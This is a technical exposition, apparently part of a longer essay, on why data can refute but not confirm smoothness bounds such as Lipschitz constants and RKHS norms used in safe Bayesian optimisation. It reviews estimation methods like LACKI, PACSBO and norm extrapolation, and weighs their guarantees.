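### Random noise and the lower confidence bound

Engineers often have no firm limit on the noise and assume a probability distribution instead, most often the normal (Gaussian) one. Any reading is then possible, however far from f, so no data can strictly contradict a bound L. A test can still reject L, with some risk of error, if the readings would be sufficiently improbable for every function that satisfies the bound. The tester chooses a number α, such as 0.05, and designs the test so that it rejects a valid bound with probability at most α.

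Running such a test for every possible L produces a lower confidence bound. Statisticians call this inverting a test. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, does it for computer simulations whose output varies randomly from run to run:

1. Run the simulation several times at each of k settings. At setting xᵢ, record the number of runs nᵢ, their mean mᵢ and their standard deviation sᵢ.
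2. For any candidate function g, measure its distance from the data by adding up √nᵢ · |g(xᵢ) − mᵢ| / sᵢ over all the settings.
3. Find the cutoff that the true function exceeds with probability α. This is possible without knowing f, because for the true function each term follows a known distribution (the absolute value of Student's t).
4. For each L, ask whether any function with a Lipschitz constant of at most L stays within the cutoff. The lower confidence bound is the smallest L for which one does.

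The true function is within the cutoff with probability at least 1 − α. When it is, its Lipschitz constant passes the test in step 4, so the smallest value that passes cannot be higher than that constant. The lower confidence bound is therefore at or below the true constant with probability at least 1 − α.

The two settings from before have means of 1.0 and 1.9 and are 0.1 apart. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume each mean has a known standard error of 0.1. For α = 0.05 the cutoff is about 3.16 standard errors, so a candidate function may depart from the two means by a total of 0.316. The function must still change by at least 0.584 between the settings, so the lower confidence bound is 5.84 and the test rejects L = 4. If the standard error is 0.2, the bound falls to 2.67 and the test does not reject L = 4.

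Noise can keep a test from rejecting a false bound even when the true values at two measured settings violate it. Suppose the true difference is 0.9 and single readings have a standard deviation of 0.4. The test then has about a 32% chance of rejecting L = 4 with 4 readings at each setting, and about a 90% chance with 16.

The test also rejects valid bounds less often than the nominal 5%. Keslin points out that this happens with cutoffs of this kind because step 3 calculates the cutoff for the true function, while step 4 picks whichever permitted function fits best. In our example, if the true difference were exactly 0.4, the most that L = 4 allows, the test would reject about 1.3% of the time. The lower rejection rate also makes invalid bounds harder to catch.

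*Optimal inference in a class of regression models* (2015) gives a lower confidence bound on C, a constant that limits how sharply a function can curve. The method averages the readings over three neighbouring intervals. If the function is nearly straight, the middle average lies close to the line between the outer two, so a large gap shows that C must be large. The paper recommends the bound for checking a model's assumptions, but adds that the data do not allow a consistent estimate of C, meaning one that approaches the true value as the data grow.

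Davies, Kovac and Meise (2007), in *Nonparametric Regression, Confidence Regions and Regularization*, start from a region that contains f with a stated probability, whatever f is. They assume independent normal noise of constant strength and evenly spaced settings. For each candidate function, they sum the errors over each stretch of neighbouring settings and divide by the square root of the number of readings in the stretch. They exclude the candidate if the result for any stretch is larger than σ√(3 log n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the total number of readings. For 500 readings this threshold is about 4.3σ. With at least 500 readings, the region contains f with a probability of at least 95%. The roughness of the smoothest function in the region is then a lower confidence bound on the roughness of f.

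Detecting a feature in noisy data can take many readings, even when some of them fall on it. In one example from Davies and colleagues, f is 0 everywhere except for a plateau of height 1 that covers 2% of the range, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. They calculate that it takes about 19,500 readings, nearly 400 of them on the plateau, to guarantee with high probability that every simplest function in the region has its peak in the right place. In simulations, their algorithm found the peak 99.6% of the time. If the plateau lay between two neighbouring settings, no number of repeats at those settings would reveal it.

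### Does a larger α give an upper bound?

Keslin accepts that nobody can estimate an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant without sampling every input, but suggests that the lower confidence bound is "in some sense" an upper bound when α is large. Raising α makes the lower confidence bound larger, and so more likely to overestimate the true constant.

In the example with a standard error of 0.1, α = 0.05 gave a bound of 5.84. Raising α to 0.5 gives 7.51, and 0.95 gives 8.60. As α approaches 1, the cutoff shrinks to zero and the bound approaches 9, the slope between the two sample means. However many settings are measured, the procedure cannot return a value above the steepest slope between the measured means, which can be far below the true constant.

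In the earlier five-reading example, a dip with slope 10 lay unseen between two readings of 1. Suppose each reading is now a mean with a standard error of 0.01. For the bound to reach 10, two neighbouring means would have to differ by 2.5, which is about 177 times the standard deviation of their difference, so the chance of this is practically zero at every α.

The guarantee also bounds the constant from the wrong side. It puts the result at or below the true constant with probability at least 1 − α. Setting α = 0.95 lowers that minimum probability to 5%, but the result could still fall at or below the true constant every time. No choice of α turns this into the guarantee needed for an upper confidence bound, which would have to lie at or above the true constant with, say, 95% probability for every function the engineer considers possible.

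Keslin argues that the bound can be used as an estimate because, if settings are drawn at random from the whole range, the test should eventually reject every L below the true constant as the number of settings grows without limit. The paper proves four lemmas towards this result but does not combine them into a theorem. Even if the result holds, it does not give a number of settings after which the estimate is close, because detecting a narrower dip would always take more settings.

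Economists face the same problem when they estimate a policy's effect, because they must assume a limit, M, on how sharply the outcome could vary for other reasons. *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression* (2016) reports that, without further assumptions, no method can estimate M from the data and keep its stated coverage for all the functions under consideration. Methods that seem to avoid the choice of M still depend on it implicitly. Undersmoothing, a popular technique, averages over windows so narrow that the error from curvature becomes negligible as data accumulate. At any given sample size, though, it keeps its stated coverage only up to some value of M, which the user never sees. Setting β = 2 in SafeOpt similarly assumes a norm bound without stating it.

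Choosing a more generous limit makes small effects harder to detect. *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals* (Freeman, 2026) studies intervals that economists widen to allow for the worst bias their assumptions permit. These intervals cannot reliably detect an effect smaller than about twice the assumed bias limit. If the limit stays fixed, more data does not help, even when the actual bias is zero, because the data cannot show that it is zero.

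### Why only one side is available

Donoho (1988) gave a general explanation for this pattern in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*. A functional is a rule that assigns a number to a whole function or distribution. One of Donoho's examples is the number of modes, or peaks, of the distribution a sample comes from. A sample can justify the statement "with 95% confidence, there are at least three modes", but it cannot in general justify "at most three", because a fourth peak could be too small to detect with a sample of that size.

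Donoho's procedure first constructs a region around the observed distribution that contains the true one with 95% probability, whatever the true one is. It then finds the smallest value that the functional takes in the region. If the true distribution is in the region, its value can't be smaller than that. The largest value in the region would be useless as an upper bound, because distributions with any number of tiny extra peaks lie arbitrarily close to every distribution.

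The procedure works well for lower semicontinuous functionals. A small enough change in the function can raise such a functional a lot but can lower it only slightly. The RKHS norm has this property when we judge closeness by the values at individual settings. The norm ‖f‖ is the least upper bound on the norms of f's interpolants. Each of those norms depends continuously on finitely many values of f, so a slight change in the values cannot lower ‖f‖ much. The change can still raise ‖f‖ a lot, because it may add detail at other settings.

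Donoho's result concerns samples from an unknown distribution. Applying the idea to noisy readings of a function f requires a confidence region for f instead. The region must be valid however rough f is, because assuming a limit on roughness would make the argument circular. Davies and colleagues constructed a region that meets this requirement, but it assumes that the noise is independent and normal.

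We can also prove directly that noisy data cannot confirm the bound. An RKHS such as the Gaussian kernel's contains an infinite sequence of orthogonal functions q₁, q₂, q₃, …, each with norm 1. At any setting x, their squared values add up to at most k(x, x), by Bessel's inequality, so qₙ(x) must approach 0 as n grows. For any number c, the functions f + c·qₙ therefore approach f at every setting, although each has a norm of at least c − ‖f‖. With normal noise and a fixed number of readings, the probability of any experimental outcome under f + c·qₙ then approaches its probability under f.

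Suppose a formula U gives an upper confidence bound that is valid for every function in the space, so that U is at least the true norm with 95% probability. For any number M, if c = M + ‖f‖, then every function f + c·qₙ has a norm of at least M, so under each of them U must be at least M with 95% probability. By the approximation, the same is true under f. Since this holds for every M, U must be infinite with at least 95% probability, even if f is zero everywhere.

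Freeman says it is fundamentally impossible to learn such a bound from data, crediting work by Low (1997) and by Cai and Low (2004). Freeman also likens this to Bahadur and Savage's 1956 result that no useful confidence interval for a mean exists if the distribution can be anything.

### Which hypotheses can data verify?

Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, turned the distinction between the two sides into an exact theorem. For them, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, namely those under which it is true. It is statistically verifiable if, for every α above zero, there is a sequence of tests, one for each sample size, with two properties:

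- If the hypothesis is false, the probability that the test declares it true is at most α at every sample size.
- If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the test declares it true approaches 1 as the sample grows.

A hypothesis is refutable if its negation is verifiable. Genin and Kelly illustrate the non-statistical version of these ideas with someone watching a computer program run. The observer can verify that the program halts by seeing it halt, but can never verify that it will run forever.

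By the theorem, a hypothesis is verifiable exactly when it is an open set in the weak topology, meaning that no sequence of distributions outside it approaches a distribution inside it. Distributions approach a limit in this topology if the probabilities they assign to events approach the limit's probabilities, except for events whose boundary has a positive probability under the limit. A hypothesis is refutable exactly when it is a closed set, meaning that no sequence of distributions inside it approaches a distribution outside it. For example, the hypothesis that a coin's probability of heads is exactly 0.5 is closed but not open. Enough tosses can refute it if it is false, but they cannot verify it, because a coin with a probability of 0.5001 would produce almost the same results.

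The main step of the proof resembles the argument about U. Suppose a hypothesis is not open. Then it is true under some distribution that is the limit of distributions under which it is false. If a sequence of tests verified the hypothesis, at some sample size the test would declare it true with probability above α under the limit distribution. At that sample size, the probability of this declaration varies continuously with the distribution. It would therefore also exceed α, the test's error limit, under a nearby distribution for which the hypothesis is false.

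The theorem requires the observations to be independent draws from a single distribution. The space of possible observations must have a notion of distance and a countable collection of basic regions, such as intervals with rational endpoints, from which one can build every open region. No distribution under consideration may give positive probability to the boundary of a basic region, since an observation exactly on a boundary might be impossible to classify at any finite precision. Genin and Kelly note that this last condition holds for all distributions with a density, which include most distributions in ordinary use.

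We can apply the theorem to a smoothness bound by treating each observation as a pair, a setting x and a reading. We draw x at random from a fixed density that covers the whole range, and the reading is f(x) plus independent normal noise of known strength. Each function f then corresponds to one distribution over pairs, and all the theorem's conditions hold. If functions approach f at every setting, their distributions approach the distribution of f.

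The hypothesis "‖f‖ ≤ B" is not open. For any f that satisfies it, the functions f + 3B·qₙ approach f while their norms are at least 2B. This holds for every f in the set, including one whose norm is far below B, so the set has no interior at all, and an engineer gains nothing by choosing B with a wide margin. The set is closed, however. If functions with norms of at most B approach a limit at every setting, then the norms of their interpolants approach those of the limit, so no interpolant of the limit has a norm above B, and neither does the limit itself. (To carry this over to the distributions, we also need a continuous kernel and a range of settings that is closed and bounded.)

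By the theorem, "‖f‖ ≤ B" is refutable but not verifiable. If a test has at most a 5% chance of declaring the bound valid for every function that violates it, then it also has at most a 5% chance of declaring the bound valid when it is true. Such a test is no better at verifying the bound than ignoring the data and declaring the bound valid at random 5% of the time.

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) uses the same theorem to show that assumptions strong enough to support certain causal conclusions are also statistically unverifiable.

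Genin and Kelly also consider a weaker standard, in which a method must eventually settle on the truth but need not limit its chance of error before then. For every closed hypothesis, some method meets this standard. A method can accept B until a suitable test rejects it, with the chances of a false alarm at all sample sizes adding up to a small total. If sampling goes on forever, this method will probably end up with the right answer, but it never yields a statement such as "B is valid with 95% confidence".

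Repeated testing of this kind requires stronger evidence at each sample size. In Genin and Kelly's construction for testing whether a proportion is above some value, the test at sample size n is allowed an error probability of only 6α/(π²n²), so that these probabilities add up to α over all sample sizes. With α = 0.05 and 100 observations, the observed proportion must exceed the value by about 0.25 to give a positive result. A single test at that sample size would require an excess of only 0.12 under the same inequality.

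Safe exploration breaks one of the theorem's conditions, because an algorithm such as SafeOpt uses earlier readings to choose each setting. The negative half of the theorem still holds. For any fixed rule that chooses the settings, the readings from f + 3B·qₙ become indistinguishable from those of f as n grows, so no such rule can verify B. But the positive half, that a false bound will eventually be rejected, may fail, because it depends on settings drawn from the whole range and a safe exploration algorithm avoids every region it has not certified. If f violates the bound only in such a region, the algorithm may never take the readings that would refute B.

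## Can the bound be estimated from data instead of assumed?

SafeOpt requires a value for L or B, and several research groups have proposed ways to compute one from measurements. No finite data set can confirm a bound, so each method relies on some other assumption. Some of these assumptions are easier to defend than a guess at B. The engineer controls one of them, random sampling, but it supports only a weaker guarantee.

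### The steepest slope so far

The simplest estimate of the Lipschitz constant L is the steepest slope between any two readings. This is usually below the true value, so Strongin's 1973 rule multiplies it by a factor greater than 1.

For noisy readings, the LACKI rule (Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference) estimates L as the steepest slope after subtracting a number λ from each difference in value. If λ is twice the noise limit η, this is the same correction as in the earlier test, so the rule returns the smallest L that the data do not refute.

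Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *Lipschitz Interpolation*, prove that this estimate converges in probability to the true constant, provided that the settings eventually fill the whole range and the noise has some chance of coming arbitrarily close to both of its limits. The noise condition is needed because the rule subtracts 2η from every difference, so it recovers the full slope only when one reading is too high by almost η and the other too low by almost η. Under the same conditions, predictions that use the estimate converge to f.

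However, the estimate approaches the true constant from below. Huang and colleagues say its main drawback is that no LACKI estimate from a finite sample gives an upper bound on the true constant. This hardly matters for predictions, since a slightly low L gives a slightly wrong curve, but the Lipschitz rule for safety needs an L at or above the true constant.

The rule also depends on a correct λ. If λ is too small, noise alone can produce an enormous slope between two readings taken very close together. If λ is too large, the rule misses real slopes. *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control* (2017) reports that the rule predicted poorly in an experiment on noise-free data with λ wrongly set to 1.

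Strongin's factor can raise the estimate above the true constant, but only if the factor is large enough. According to Huang and colleagues, there is no easy principled way to choose it, because the right value depends on the second derivatives of f, which are also unknown. In the earlier example with five readings of 1 and an unseen dip, every observed slope is 0, so the estimate remains 0 whatever the factor.

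Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, call Strongin's overestimates "provably unreliable" and propose an alternative. They want to use records of a machine's past operation to design a safe first controller for it, knowing only part of how it behaves. Their method treats the slopes between all pairs of readings as a sample from a probability distribution whose upper end is the true Lipschitz constant. It replaces each slope with a small smooth hump and adds up the humps to obtain a density. The estimate is the highest slope at which this density is still above a small number β. Because each hump extends past the slope it replaces, the estimate can be higher than the steepest slope in the data.

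In the paper's tests, which ran the method 100 times on each of five functions with 100 or 500 readings, every estimate was above the true constant. For a function on which Strongin's rule is known to fail, the true constant is 8.378, and the average estimate with β = 0.01 was 8.969 from 100 readings and 8.507 from 500.

They prove something weaker. They assume that f is twice differentiable and that the region spanned by the data contains the steepest slope. Then, for any sufficiently small δ, the probability that some pair of n random readings has a slope of at least (1 − δ)L − C₀δ, where L is the true constant, approaches 1 as n grows. This limits how far the steepest observed slope falls below L, but it doesn't show that the smoothed estimate makes up the difference. Both C₀ and how small δ must be depend on f. If f has a very narrow dip, δ must be very small for the theorem to apply,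 and the theorem then requires a huge number of readings. The test functions had no features that narrow.

### What random sampling guarantees

Jin, Khajenejad and Yong (2020), in *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction*, use a version of the LACKI rule that also allows for errors in the recorded settings. They support it with a classical result from learning theory. If an estimate comes from N random draws, where

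N ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ),

then with probability greater than 1 − δ, a fresh draw violates it with probability less than ε. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives 690.8, so 691 draws are enough.

Each draw is a random pair of settings whose slope we record, and the estimate is the largest slope recorded. The estimate falls below the steepest 1% of slopes that such pairs can produce only if all 691 draws miss that 1%, which has probability 0.99⁶⁹¹, or about 0.00096. The draws must be independent, so 691 pairs require 1,382 separate settings. We can still compare every setting with every other, because the extra comparisons can only raise the estimate.

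This result needs no assumption about the smoothness of f. It requires only that the draws be independent and come from one fixed distribution, which an engineer can arrange. But it limits only how often pairs violate the estimate, not by how much. It therefore does not support Jin and colleagues' conclusion that, with enough data, the estimate will be close to the true constant with high probability. Suppose f equals 1 on the range from 0 to 1, except for a dip to −0.25 that is 0.0001 wide. The true Lipschitz constant is 25,000. With a probability of about 87%, none of the 1,382 settings falls in the dip and the estimate is 0. The guarantee still holds, because only about one random pair in 5,000 has a point in the dip.

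Random pairs of settings also tend to be farther apart than the pairs that matter for safety. Two random settings between 0 and 1 are a third apart on average, whereas the Lipschitz rule compares a new setting with a measured one nearby. Short, steep stretches show up mainly in close pairs, which random sampling seldom produces.

The guarantee fails when the learner chooses its own inputs. Suppose f equals 1 up to the setting 0.5 and then falls with slope 10, and the threshold h is 0. A cautious learner draws all its random settings from the half it knows to be safe. Its estimate of L is 0, which is correct for fresh pairs from that half. But with L = 0, the Lipschitz rule certifies the entire range as safe, including every harmful setting above 0.6. The guarantee covers only the region the learner sampled, and the learner uses the estimate to justify choosing settings outside it.

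A method like SafeOpt also doesn't choose settings at random within the range. It prioritizes settings where its uncertainty is greatest or where a good result would enlarge the safe set, which is where an error in L does the most damage. If 1% of settings violate the estimate, the next ten trials could all come from that 1%.

A similar problem arises when a machine's own motion determines the inputs, because each state then depends on the one before. Huang and colleagues note that their convergence result may fail in this case, since the LACKI estimate may stay too small if the machine never visits the steep regions.

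### Simulated functions that fit the data

A group at Aalto University and Uppsala University sets the norm bound B by simulation instead of guessing it. Their program generates many random functions that fit the readings up to noise, computes each function's norm, and uses these norms to set B. Each function is a weighted sum of finitely many bumps with known weights, so the program can compute its norm. Some of the bumps are centred at the measured settings, and the program chooses their weights to make the function fit the readings. The others have random centres and random weights between −a and a, where the engineer chooses a and the number of bumps.

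Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) published the first version in *PACSBO*. Their theorem sets B to the average norm of q simulated functions plus a margin. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of q independent numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. If the expected norm of a simulated function is at least ‖f‖, then B is at least ‖f‖ with probability at least 1 − δ. But that expected norm is a fixed number that depends only on the data and the engineer's choices for the simulator, so assuming it is at least ‖f‖ means assuming a norm bound. Hoeffding's inequality covers only the error from simulating q functions instead of infinitely many.

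The PACSBO paper acknowledges that some functions violate its assumption, especially when ‖f‖ is large, there are few readings and a is small. In one of its experiments, the true norm was 2 and a was only 0.04. SafeOpt with B = 0.4 made unsafe trials, while PACSBO stayed safe. The theorem gives no meaningful protection when a is that small, so PACSBO's safety came from the neural network it also uses to predict the norm.

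Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, replace the average with a percentile. They use the scenario approach, a method from control engineering that satisfies an uncertain requirement by satisfying it for many random examples. In each round, their algorithm does the following:

1. Simulate m functions that fit the readings and sort them by norm.
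2. Discard the r functions with the largest norms, where r is the largest number for which a coin with probability γ of heads would show at most r heads in m tosses with probability at most κ.
3. Set B to the largest remaining norm.

A neural network again supplies a floor for B, but the theorem does not depend on it.

By Theorem 1, B is at least ‖f‖ with probability at least 1 − γ, and this holds with confidence at least 1 − κ. The reasoning is much the same as for the random slopes. If more than a fraction γ of all possible simulated functions had norms above some value, it would be unlikely for r or fewer of the m functions to exceed it. So B is probably high enough to cover all but a fraction γ of the simulator's functions. The confidence 1 − κ allows for an unlucky set of m functions, and the probability 1 − γ refers to one further function from the same source.

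The theorem requires enough functions to discard at least one, which means

(1 − γ)ᵐ⁻¹ (1 + γ(m − 1)) ≤ κ.

For γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, the left-hand side is 0.0105 at m = 63 and 0.0096 at m = 64, so at least 64 functions are needed. If the algorithm always kept the largest norm, 44 would be enough. Tokmak and colleagues simulate 1,000 functions, which lets them discard nearly 80 and set B at about the 92nd percentile of the simulated norms.

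None of this yet concerns the real f. The connection is their Assumption 2, which treats ‖f‖ as an independent draw from the same distribution as the simulated norms, given the readings so far. To see how much work this assumption does, take exact readings and let ρ be a simulated function. Since ρ passes through the data, the earlier Pythagorean equation applies to it:

‖ρ‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖ρ − s‖².

The readings determine ‖s‖². The other term depends on where the measurements were taken and how the engineer set up the simulator, but not on the measured values. The method therefore relies on the simulator for the part of the norm that the data cannot determine.

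The five readings of 1 show how much that answer can vary. With the kernel exp(−|x − z|), the interpolant's norm is 1.22, while the function with the unseen dip has a norm of 3.73. Suppose the simulator uses 500 bumps, five of them at the measured settings. Each of the other 495 adds a²/3 · P(x)² to the squared norm on average, and the mean of P(x)² over the range is 0.083. With a = 1, a typical simulated norm is therefore about 3.9, and B is high enough to cover the dip. With a = 0.1, it is about 1.28, and practically no simulated function reaches 3.73. Both simulators fit the readings perfectly, so the readings can't be used to choose between them. A dip of the same depth but a tenth as wide has a norm of about 11.2, which is too high even for a = 1.

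Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that f is a fixed function and that nobody has access to "nature's probability space", so their assumption amounts to having an oracle that can sample from it. By generating random functions they "impose a prior on f", which puts them essentially in the Bayesian setting. They respond that some assumption of regularity is unavoidable, that fixing B in advance also restricts f, and that their own restriction is generous, since with 500 bumps and a = 1 the simulated norms could in principle reach 500. They also argue that their bound adjusts as readings accumulate, while SafeOpt keeps the value the engineer chose.

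These are good reasons to prefer the method to a blind guess, but the method also changes what the guarantee means. In SafeOpt's theorem f is fixed, and the failure probability δ accounts only for unlucky noise. Here a second probability, γ, accounts for the choice of f. With γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, as in the experiments, all trials are safe with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and with a confidence of 99%. An engineer with one particular robot can rely on that figure only to the extent that the simulator matches the world.

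The simulated functions may not match f in unsafe regions, where the match matters most. Tokmak and colleagues expect f to be especially rough there, and they illustrate this with a system whose state is multiplied by a fixed number at every step. The state shrinks towards zero if the number is 0.9999 but grows without limit if it is 1.0001. Yet the simulator spreads its bumps evenly over the range, as if unsafe regions were no rougher than safe ones. To keep a rough region far away from making the algorithm too cautious, they estimate separate norms in small cubes around the measured settings. This helps the system explore, but each cube needs its own version of Assumption 2, and the cubes that allow the safe set to grow contain untested settings.

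A second difficulty is that SafeOpt needs a valid bound in every round. Tokmak and colleagues claim that their bounds are valid in all rounds jointly with probability 1 − γ. Their proof sets B to the smallest estimate so far, so one estimate that is too low keeps B too low in all later rounds, and this error can occur in any round. Over T rounds, the probability of at least one such error can exceed γ, and in general is only guaranteed to be at most T times γ. The printed algorithm keeps the larger value instead. That would make the joint claim true, because a bound that is high enough in the first round would stay high enough. But B could then never become tighter, and since the printed version starts from infinity, B would never become finite.

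The experiments are nevertheless encouraging. On 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10, the method underestimated the norm for only two, or 1%, where γ allows 10%. On a function with norm 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials with B = 1 and failed to find the optimum in the available time with B = 25. The new method stayed safe and found the optimum. It also improved the controllers of six simulated machines without a safety violation. On a real inverted pendulum, it ran 30 safe trials and improved the controller considerably.

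The artificial functions were random sums of bumps, so they resembled the simulator's functions by design. Nobody knows the true norms for the simulated machines or the pendulum, so those runs can show that the algorithm behaved safely but not that B was a valid bound.

### Extrapolating the norm

If the interpolant's norm rises towards ‖f‖ in a regular pattern as measurements become denser, one can try to estimate ‖f‖ by extrapolating that pattern. An earlier heuristic assumed the pattern was exponential. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, by Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), derives the pattern from a theorem.

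The theorem covers kernels such as the Matérn family, whose RKHS contains functions with a limited number of derivatives. (The Gaussian kernel is excluded, because no sufficiently sharp convergence results exist for it yet.) Let H be the largest distance from any setting in the range to the nearest measured one. If f is somewhat smoother than membership of the RKHS requires, then

‖f − s‖ ≤ C · Hᵖ

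for some constant C and some positive power p, which grows with the extra smoothness of f. The converse also holds, so the rate at which the error shrinks reveals how smooth f is.

Since ‖s‖² equals ‖f‖² minus ‖f − s‖², the squared norm of the interpolant should approach ‖f‖² at a regular rate. Algorithm 1 measures f on successively finer grids, computes ‖s‖² for each, and fits the curve c − c′ · H^β to these values. The curve approaches c as the gap size H shrinks to zero, so the estimate of ‖f‖ is √c. For example, suppose each new grid halves the gaps and the squared norms are 10, 15 and 17.5. The increases halve from 5 to 2.5, so the curve levels off at 20 and the estimate is about 4.47.

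Algorithm 2 aims for an upper bound. It uses nested grids, each containing all the points of the one before, and computes the norm of the difference between successive interpolants. Because the grids are nested, these differences are orthogonal, and ‖f‖² is the squared norm of the first interpolant plus the squared norms of all the later differences. The algorithm fits a power of H to the norms it has computed, then uses the fitted curve to sum the whole infinite series, including the terms for grids that are never measured.

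Wenzel and colleagues tested both algorithms on six functions of one variable, with up to 513 points, and three functions of two variables, with up to 6,561 points. They used three Matérn kernels, numbered 0 to 2 in order of increasing smoothness. The true norm is known and finite in 16 of the cases, and the estimates come very close to it. The table shows four of these cases.

| Function and kernel | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 ("upper bound") | True norm |
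|---|---|---|---|
| sin(2πx), Matérn 0 | 4.49859 | 4.49873 | 4.49880 |
| sin(2πx), Matérn 1 | 21.18989 | 21.28833 | 21.19207 |
| sin(2πx), Matérn 2 | 64.73353 | 65.03068 | 64.68946 |
| (x² − 1)², Matérn 2 | 7.30864 | 7.31385 | 7.30122 |

They write that Algorithm 2 "always provides an upper bound on the true RKHS norm", but the first row of the table contradicts this. For this kernel and function, a hand calculation gives a norm of √((4π² + 1)/2), which confirms the true value of 4.49880, and the supposed upper bound is 0.00007 below it. An error this small would hardly matter in practice, but it shows that Algorithm 2 returns an estimate, not a bound. A least-squares curve runs through the middle of the observed differences, not above them, so the total can fall below ‖f‖².

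The error can be much larger if f has detail finer than the finest grid. Suppose the 513 points are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, 1/256 apart, and f is sin(2πx) plus a triangular spike of height 1 that fits between two neighbouring points. The spike is zero at every grid point, so the two algorithms still return 4.49859 and 4.49873. But with the Matérn 0 kernel, the spike alone has a norm of about 22.6, and the true norm of f is about 23.1.

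The altered function still satisfies the theorem's conditions, because a triangular spike is smooth enough for this kernel, and the inequality holds with a larger C. The theorem proves that some C exists but doesn't give its value. Both algorithms must therefore also assume that the grids are already fine enough to show the final pattern. Wenzel and colleagues recommend starting with a grid dense enough for this, but how dense it must be depends on the unknown f.

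They acknowledge that although the convergence results are exact, the algorithms are "to some extent heuristic" because they use only finitely many points. They compare this to the common practice of treating an average as normally distributed, which rests on a theorem about infinitely large samples. The comparison is fair, but statisticians can bound the error of the normal approximation for a finite sample only by assuming a limit on how heavy the distribution's tails are. A finite-sample guarantee here would also need a numerical limit on something unknown.

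Wenzel and colleagues' practical example is a controller for a chemical reactor. It solves an optimisation problem at every time step, which can take too long, so engineers want to replace it with an interpolant that is quick to evaluate. To keep the safety guarantees, the interpolant must stay within 0.0051 of the original controller everywhere, and proving this requires a bound on the original controller's norm. Algorithm 1, which doesn't aim for an upper bound, estimated the norm at 45.96. Wenzel and colleagues then built an interpolant from 50 random points and found that its error stayed within the limit implied by this estimate at every point on a 100 by 100 grid.

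This is useful evidence that the error limit works for this controller, but weaker evidence about the norm. The limit is set by the worst function with a given norm, and most functions stay well inside it. A function whose norm is considerably above 45.96 could therefore pass at all 10,000 points. The check also cannot detect a violation between the grid points.

The reactor suits the method because the unknown function is a computer program, so engineers can evaluate it at any setting without noise or danger, as the method requires. Wenzel and colleagues leave noisy or restricted measurements to future work and note that the dense grids limit the method to problems with few dimensions. The method can't yet be used for safe exploration, because a grid over the whole range would include the harmful settings that the bound is supposed to help the system avoid.

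## What further knowledge would allow a bound to be confirmed?

The proof that data cannot confirm a bound works by adding to f a bump that is zero at every measured setting. If the engineer knows something about f that rules out such bumps, the proof no longer applies, and a finite set of readings may be enough to confirm the bound. That knowledge cannot come from the readings, and it is usually another claim about f at every setting, like the bound.

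### Shape and curvature

Suppose the five readings at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are again all 1, but the engineer also knows that f never decreases. Then f(x) cannot be below f(0) or above f(1), so f equals 1 everywhere. This confirms L = 4 and every other Lipschitz bound.

This works only because the readings are equal. If f is 1 at the setting 0.5 and 2 at 0.75, a non-decreasing function could make the whole rise within a thousandth of a unit, with a slope of 1,000, so the readings confirm no bound on the slope. They do confirm that f is at least 1 between the two settings, which is what safety requires. Knowing the function's shape can make a smoothness bound unnecessary, but only in one direction. If a robot arm's safety margin shrinks as its speed rises, a safe trial at speed 12 shows that all lower speeds are safe, but it doesn't show that any higher speed is.

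Fiedler (2025), in *Contributions to Kernel Methods in Systems and Control*, derives bounds on a function from its known shape when each reading may be off by up to a fixed amount. If the function is non-decreasing, its value at a setting is at least the highest reading to the left minus the noise limit, and at most the lowest reading to the right plus the noise limit. Fiedler illustrates this with 30 readings of a function described as non-decreasing, but the printed formula, x + 0.3 sin(2πx), falls from 0.59 to 0.41 between the settings 0.34 and 0.66. Unless this is a misprint, the shape assumption was false, and the noise of up to 0.2 per reading could have hidden that, because only a drop of more than 0.4 between two readings would refute the assumption.

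A limit on curvature also rules out narrow dips. Suppose |f″| ≤ M everywhere, and two readings a distance d apart differ by Δ. The average slope over the gap is Δ/d. The slope at one end of the gap can differ from this average by at most Md/2, because the points in the gap are on average d/2 away from that end, and the slope changes by at most M per unit. Other points in the gap are closer to the rest of it on average, so nowhere in the gap does the slope exceed

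|Δ|/d + Md/2.

Suppose we know that the second derivative of f is at most M = 8 in absolute value, and that the readings are equal and spaced d = 0.25 apart. Then the slope between readings is at most Md/2 = 1 in absolute value, which confirms the bound L = 4. Between two readings, f can drop by at most Md²/8 = 0.0625, so it stays above 0.93.

The engineer doesn't need a precise value for M. The five readings confirm L = 4 for any M up to 32, and they rule out harmful settings for any M below 128. Halving the gaps between readings quadruples the limit of 128 to 512, whereas it only doubled the critical slope in the earlier example. Extra readings therefore help someone who can bound the curvature more than someone who can bound only the slope.

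But M is itself a smoothness bound, so data can only refute it. A smooth dip to −0.25 between the first two readings would need a curvature of at least 160 somewhere, and the readings don't exclude that. A limit on the third derivative would let the engineer confirm M, but the engineer would then have to justify that limit, and so on, unless one of these limits is known from something other than the data.

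### Functions of a known form

The chain ends if f belongs to a family with finitely many adjustable numbers. If f is a polynomial of degree 4 or less, five exact readings determine it, so if all five are 1, f is constant. If the readings are noisy, ordinary regression gives upper and lower confidence limits for each coefficient, which together give an upper confidence bound on the slope.

Everything then depends on the degree. If f may have degree 5, the function

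1 + c · x(x − 0.25)(x − 0.5)(x − 0.75)(x − 1)

passes through all five readings for every c. With c = 300, it falls below zero near the setting 0.91. One extra coefficient is enough to bring back the original problem.

Another exception is the Paley-Wiener space, an infinite-dimensional RKHS of band-limited functions, which contain no frequencies above some limit η. Its squared norm is the integral of f(x)² over the whole line. This norm depends on the average of f², which random sampling estimates well, whereas most RKHS norms depend directly on how sharply f changes between the readings.

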